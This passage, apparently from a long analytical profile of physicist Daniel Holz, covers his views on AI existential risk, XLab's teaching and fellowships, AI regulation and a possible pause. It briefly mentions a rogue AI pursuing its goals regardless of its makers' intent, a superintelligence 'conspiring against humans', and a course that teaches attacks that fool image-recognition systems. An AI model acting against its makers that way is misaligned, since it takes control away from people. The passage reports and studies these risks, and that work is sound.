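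Shapira answered that the profit motive solves problems when people can fail and try again, but that a runaway AI would not allow a second attempt. Holz told him to apply the same argument to the climate. Measures take a decade or more to have their full effect, so if governments wait until the damage is intolerable, they can't quickly undo it. Shapira replied that there were fifty years to deal with the climate but perhaps two to deal with superintelligence.

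A general faith in invention does not answer Holz's question, because anyone who relies on invention to deal with climate change needs a reason not to rely on it for AI. But Shapira had a fairly good reason. Climate change gives decades of warning, and partial remedies already exist, including renewable energy, which Holz himself describes as cheaper than fossil fuels. Nothing comparable will be ready for superintelligence if it is two years away. But Holz thought it could be decades away, which would give AI researchers time to invent things too and make the two cases more alike. The comparison therefore depends largely on when superintelligence will arrive, which Holz was unwilling to forecast firmly.

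They never agreed on how dangerous climate change is. Shapira said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses the science, does not predict extinction, and he put the chance that climate change decimates the population at 2% at most. Holz thought Shapira was underrating the severe effects on society described in the panel's reports, and that burning all the coal would make mass dislocation very likely. Shapira began to suspect that Holz accepted every possible catastrophe, so he asked about landfills, which Holz said were no problem from a planetary perspective.

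Holz said he is equally concerned about AI, biological threats, climate change and nuclear weapons. Earlier in the interview, however, he had conceded that climate change by itself, over the coming decades, is not on the level of a full nuclear war and will probably kill fewer people directly. His case for ranking it with the others therefore depends on how much it increases the other dangers, and he gave no values for those interaction terms.

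## His proposals for action: teaching, regulation and a pause

Holz wants governments to regulate AI companies and thinks a pause in AI development would probably be good for the world. Apart from the Clock, his practical work is mostly teaching, and he is much more specific about teaching than about regulation. When Shapira asked him for an ideal global solution, he said he couldn't "point to one thing" that would make everything fine.

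### Why he founded XLab

Holz told Frazier and colleagues that students kept coming to him with their worries. Most worried about the climate, some of the better informed about nuclear weapons, and many about AI. They asked how to learn more or build a career working on these risks, and he could only suggest that they pick one topic and specialize. A student could become a climate expert in the geophysics department, but had no clear way to study how a changing climate might disrupt politics or the economy. In 2026 he told Shapira that existential risk had no real research community, no journal and no major.

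Holz was exaggerating about the research community, since he had himself mentioned groups at Cambridge, Stanford and MIT to Frazier and colleagues. The Cambridge center was founded in 2012, and according to Physics Today it started a master's program in 2025 with about 30 students from 14 countries. But these groups didn't help undergraduates in Chicago. In the long term, Holz wants a new academic discipline with its own departments, though he would accept a minor at first.

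XLab grew partly out of "Are We Doomed?", the course he teaches with Evans. Holz told Galchen that after a run of discoveries about black holes and neutron stars, he fell into "a postpartum depression of sorts" and wanted to do something that felt relevant. He and Evans first taught the course online in spring 2021, to more than 75 undergraduates. In University of Chicago Magazine's *Are we doomed?*, Holz counted AI among the threats still "waiting in the wings."

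AI was more prominent when they taught the course again in early 2024. The syllabus, *Are We Doomed?* (Holz and Evans, 2024), still opened with the Clock and nuclear war, and Bronson was the first guest. But that January Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning who had left Google the year before, lectured to the class by Zoom. When a student asked him how well AI safeguards might work, he answered, "My advice is to be seventy-six," which was his age. Galchen reports that the students had prepared by reading about AI-designed bioweapons, AI surveillance and a rogue AI that pursues its goals regardless of what its makers intended.

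Holz was teaching the argument about loss of control only weeks before he told an audience at International House that he didn't see AI as a current existential threat. Teachers often assign arguments they don't accept, and he had told Newswise in 2021 that the class had no agenda, but he already knew the argument when he expressed his doubts in 2024. When UChicago News asked him after that term for the scariest scenario, he discussed nuclear war and climate change, called disinformation "the fear of the day," and didn't mention AI. He has since told Shapira that Yudkowsky and Soares's book will probably be on the next reading list.

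Under its earlier name, the Chicago School of Existential Risk, XLab's summer fellowship was a 12-week program on AI and biosecurity with a page on the website of the campus effective altruism group. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Holz doesn't mention the fellowship's origin in his long interviews, but it supports his remark to Shapira that AI has always been part of what XLab is about.

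### The AI projects

More than 100 students have taken part in the fellowship since 2022, Holz told Physics Today. In 2025 it covered AI, natural and engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, and "risk multipliers" such as migration caused by climate change, according to the University of Chicago. For 2026 XLab narrowed it to AI safety, nuclear security and the overlap between them. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* describes a group of 15 to 20 fellows who each choose a research question, find an expert adviser with the staff's help, and produce a substantial piece of writing in ten weeks. Each fellow receives $10,000 with room and board, and those doing technical work get another $4,000 for computing.

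The narrowing is odd, because Holz ranks biological threats level with AI. He also told Physics Today that students are not satisfied when told to work on only one threat. Funding may partly explain it. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $380,800 for the fellowship in 2025, after a call for work on the risks of "transformative AI," according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago* (2025). An earlier grant of $380,000, listed in Future of Life Institute's *The University of Chicago* (2023), had broader purposes, including undergraduate courses and an eventual minor. Applicants may also have wanted to work on AI. Either way, the program's subjects are not a reliable guide to how Holz ranks the dangers.

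XLab also offers students a free online course that he calls an AI safety primer. *Introducing the XLab AI Security Guide* describes what may be the same course. The guide begins with older methods of attacking AI systems, including ways to fool image-recognition programs, and has students repeat influential experiments on a small scale. It presents these methods as groundwork for later research and notes that they may not bear directly on existential risk.

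Holz's students are also trying to reproduce published results in AI safety, which could change what people believe about the danger. Holz mentioned this after Shapira brought up the economist Tyler Cowen, who has said that no convincing peer-reviewed papers show a high near-term risk from AI. Holz said the students had already failed to reproduce some results, but didn't say which. The effort is probably connected with Second Look, XLab's summer 2026 fellowship for repeating AI safety experiments. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the founding document for a team doing such work, says that nobody had systematically checked the field's experiments. It also says that researchers seem to agree that some of the work is poor, but not on which work. Cowen and Shapira both have a reason to want these replications done, because a failed one can undermine a reassuring result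 as easily as an alarming one.

Jo Jiao, who helped start XLab's undergraduate AI safety group, told Physics Today that the two main worries are people misusing AI and a superintelligent system "conspiring against humans." Holz told the magazine that AI risk is "generally AI plus something else," such as nuclear command, infrastructure, cyberattacks or disinformation. His examples didn't include loss of control, which he had discussed at length with Shapira four months earlier.

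### The scientists of 1945

Holz often compares AI researchers who raise the alarm with the Bulletin's founders. In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had very few. But the founders expected that other countries would build them, that far more powerful hydrogen bombs would follow, and that an arms race could end in a third world war. Holz told Frazier and colleagues that everything they foresaw has happened except the war. He found that instructive now that some of the experts building AI are "freaked out" as well.

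The comparison is a good argument for listening to people who understand a technology, since they may see where it is heading first. It is weaker evidence that today's warnings are correct, because we can't infer how often insiders are right from one famous case in which they were. The founders also had a working bomb to reason from, whereas the AI researchers are warning about a superintelligence that nobody has built, and they disagree about it. Shapira pointed out that Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, puts the chance of doom below 0.1%.

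Private ownership also makes AI harder to stop. The founders had to persuade one government, while the companies building AI are in more than one country and hope to make money from it. But governments can regulate companies within their borders, and Holz's proposals rely on this. They can't regulate another government's weapons program, and no state legislature could have imposed reporting rules on the Manhattan Project.

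The founders' story is also less encouraging than Holz makes it sound, because they gave their warning and the arms race happened anyway. He told a similar story about the climate in More To The Story's *Is AI Pushing Us Closer to Nuclear Disaster?* (2025), a podcast interview with the journalist Al Letson. The Bulletin was covering climate change in the 1970s, but its scientists assumed that people would deal with it. The board added climate to the Clock only in 2007, when it was no longer clear that they would. If information wasn't enough in either case, teaching students about AI probably won't be enough either. Holz seems to accept this, since he told Frazier and colleagues that much of what needs doing is political.

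### Companies and the law

In the July 2025 interview with Letson, Holz said only that the world needs "some sort of controls on AI" and that Europe was ahead of others but not doing enough or moving fast enough. He went further with Shapira the following February. He said that many company leaders will admit the risks in private but have decided that the technology is worth it, and he doubted that the people who "have the most to gain" should decide how much risk is acceptable.

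Some of those leaders say they would welcome regulation if it applied everywhere. Others object that countries will never agree and that nobody could check whether they complied. "That may all be true, but nonetheless, we should try," Holz said.

In a project relevant to verifying AI agreements, some of Holz's students are using AI tools to map the data centers where companies train and run AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that no comprehensive public database of these sites exists, and suggests that satellite images could help to verify future agreements. An image can show a large new building and its power supply but not what the computers inside are doing, so inspectors would need other evidence to enforce a limit on training. Holz told Shapira that the map could also serve as a target list if a country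 feared that a rival was about to develop superintelligence. He added that small nuclear reactors might stand beside the data centers, and would then become targets too.

Holz named New York's RAISE Act, similar legislation in California and European regulation as examples of people struggling with the problem. He said a former XLab student played a major role in getting the New York bill passed. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). These requirements let the public see how a company manages its risks, but the company still writes the framework. Its leaders also still decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision Holz wanted to take away from them.

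He also said that the public could reasonably demand "some sort of assurances" that a new system will be safe, for example that it is aligned. He didn't say what evidence a company would have to produce or who would judge it. This is a large gap because researchers don't yet know how to demonstrate that a highly capable system is aligned. A law that required proof might therefore stop development altogether, and accepting a company's word instead would change very little.

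### Whether to pause

Shapira argued that superintelligence could be so close that governments must pause development or prepare to do so. Holz said he would have no problem with a pause and that it "would likely be better for the world." But he was less sure that a pause was the place "to put all our chips." He pointed to the enormous investments in AI, which he compared to many Manhattan Projects, and to the poor relations between the major powers.

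He explained his doubt about an immediate pause with an old argument among opponents of nuclear weapons. Nearly all of them want to abolish the weapons, but some work for arms control, which limits arsenals and tries to keep the balance between them stable. Others think no balance will stay stable forever, and fear that arms control hinders abolition by making the weapons seem manageable. Holz focuses on what is achievable now. Abolition within a year is not, and he suspects that an immediate pause in AI isn't either, so he would also prepare for continued AI development through regulation and heavy investment in safety research.

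In one way, the parallel with abolition makes a pause look harder than it is. Abolition would require governments to give up weapons they already own and rely on, while a pause would require companies not to build systems that don't exist yet. A closer parallel is mirror life, which Holz's board has asked the world not to create. Pausing AI is harder than forgoing mirror life mainly because of the money involved, as Holz recognized.

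Shapira granted that a pause would be a hard fight, but said that building superintelligence and then regretting it would be harder. Holz agreed. Their argument is a good reason to want a pause, but it doesn't settle how much effort to spend on getting one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 15%, and that a campaign for a pause would remove all of it but has a 5% chance of success. The campaign would lower the expected risk by 0.75 percentage points. A campaign for rules that remove only a tenth of the risk, with a 50% chance of success, would lower it by the same amount. The choice depends on how likely each campaign is to succeed, which neither man estimated.

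Holz and Shapira came closest to a joint plan when Shapira suggested preparing now, with a central off switch and arrangements for pausing later. Holz called such measures "common sense." The measures fit his position well because they would be useful even to someone who doubts a pause will come soon.

The politics changed within months. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but Holz had more reason to doubt what was achievable when the companies were all pushing ahead.

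### Laureates and voters

XLab has also tried to influence governments directly, so far mostly on nuclear weapons. In summer 2025 it ran the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which brought laureates and nuclear experts to the Chicago campus. Holz told Shapira that the participants produced concrete, achievable recommendations, which the organizers had presented to the United Nations and would present there again.

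A meeting in Rome the next year also addressed AI. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that more than a dozen laureates signed the Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons on July 16, 2026. The assembly, which met at the Vatican, warned that the two technologies together are eroding human control over existential decisions, and urged governments to halt both arms races. It is unclear whether Holz took part, but he had told Letson that he was most nervous about AI in nuclear command.

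Holz admits he struggles with what to tell everyone else. He advised Shapira's audience to stay informed, talk to friends and family, vote, and contact their representatives, who he said almost never get calls about nuclear weapons or AI. He also thinks people should use whatever skills they have. For example, an artist might make art about the risks, and a lawyer might work on the legal questions. He wants to encourage people as well as alarm them. "There is a path away from doom. I just hope we take it," he said on *Existential Risk* in July 2025. KERA, a Texas public radio station, introduced its February 2025 interview with him by asking why the Clock's record setting was hopeful.

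Most of these hosts sympathized with Holz and rarely asked him to defend a proposal. Frazier had taught a session for XLab's fellows. Letson asked whether his dread of AI made him an alarmist, and Holz said no. Holz then called an AI takeover a concern but "very extreme," and said his main existential worry at the time was AI in the military. Letson didn't ask how likely a takeover was. Even Shapira, who had pressed him hard on the Clock, mostly agreed with him about XLab and regulation.

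Nobody asked Holz how he would know whether XLab is reducing the risk, or at what level of risk a company should have to stop. He told Frazier and colleagues that some XLab fellows go on to AI safety labs and others to graduate school or government, but he gave no figures and nobody asked for any. His closing requests to Shapira's viewers were fairly definite, but they were about other subjects: renew New START, don't resume explosive nuclear tests, prepare for pandemics and move to renewable energy. Shapira made the only request about AI, which was that people vote for international coordination on a pause. Holz called it a great call to action and added the nuclear risk.
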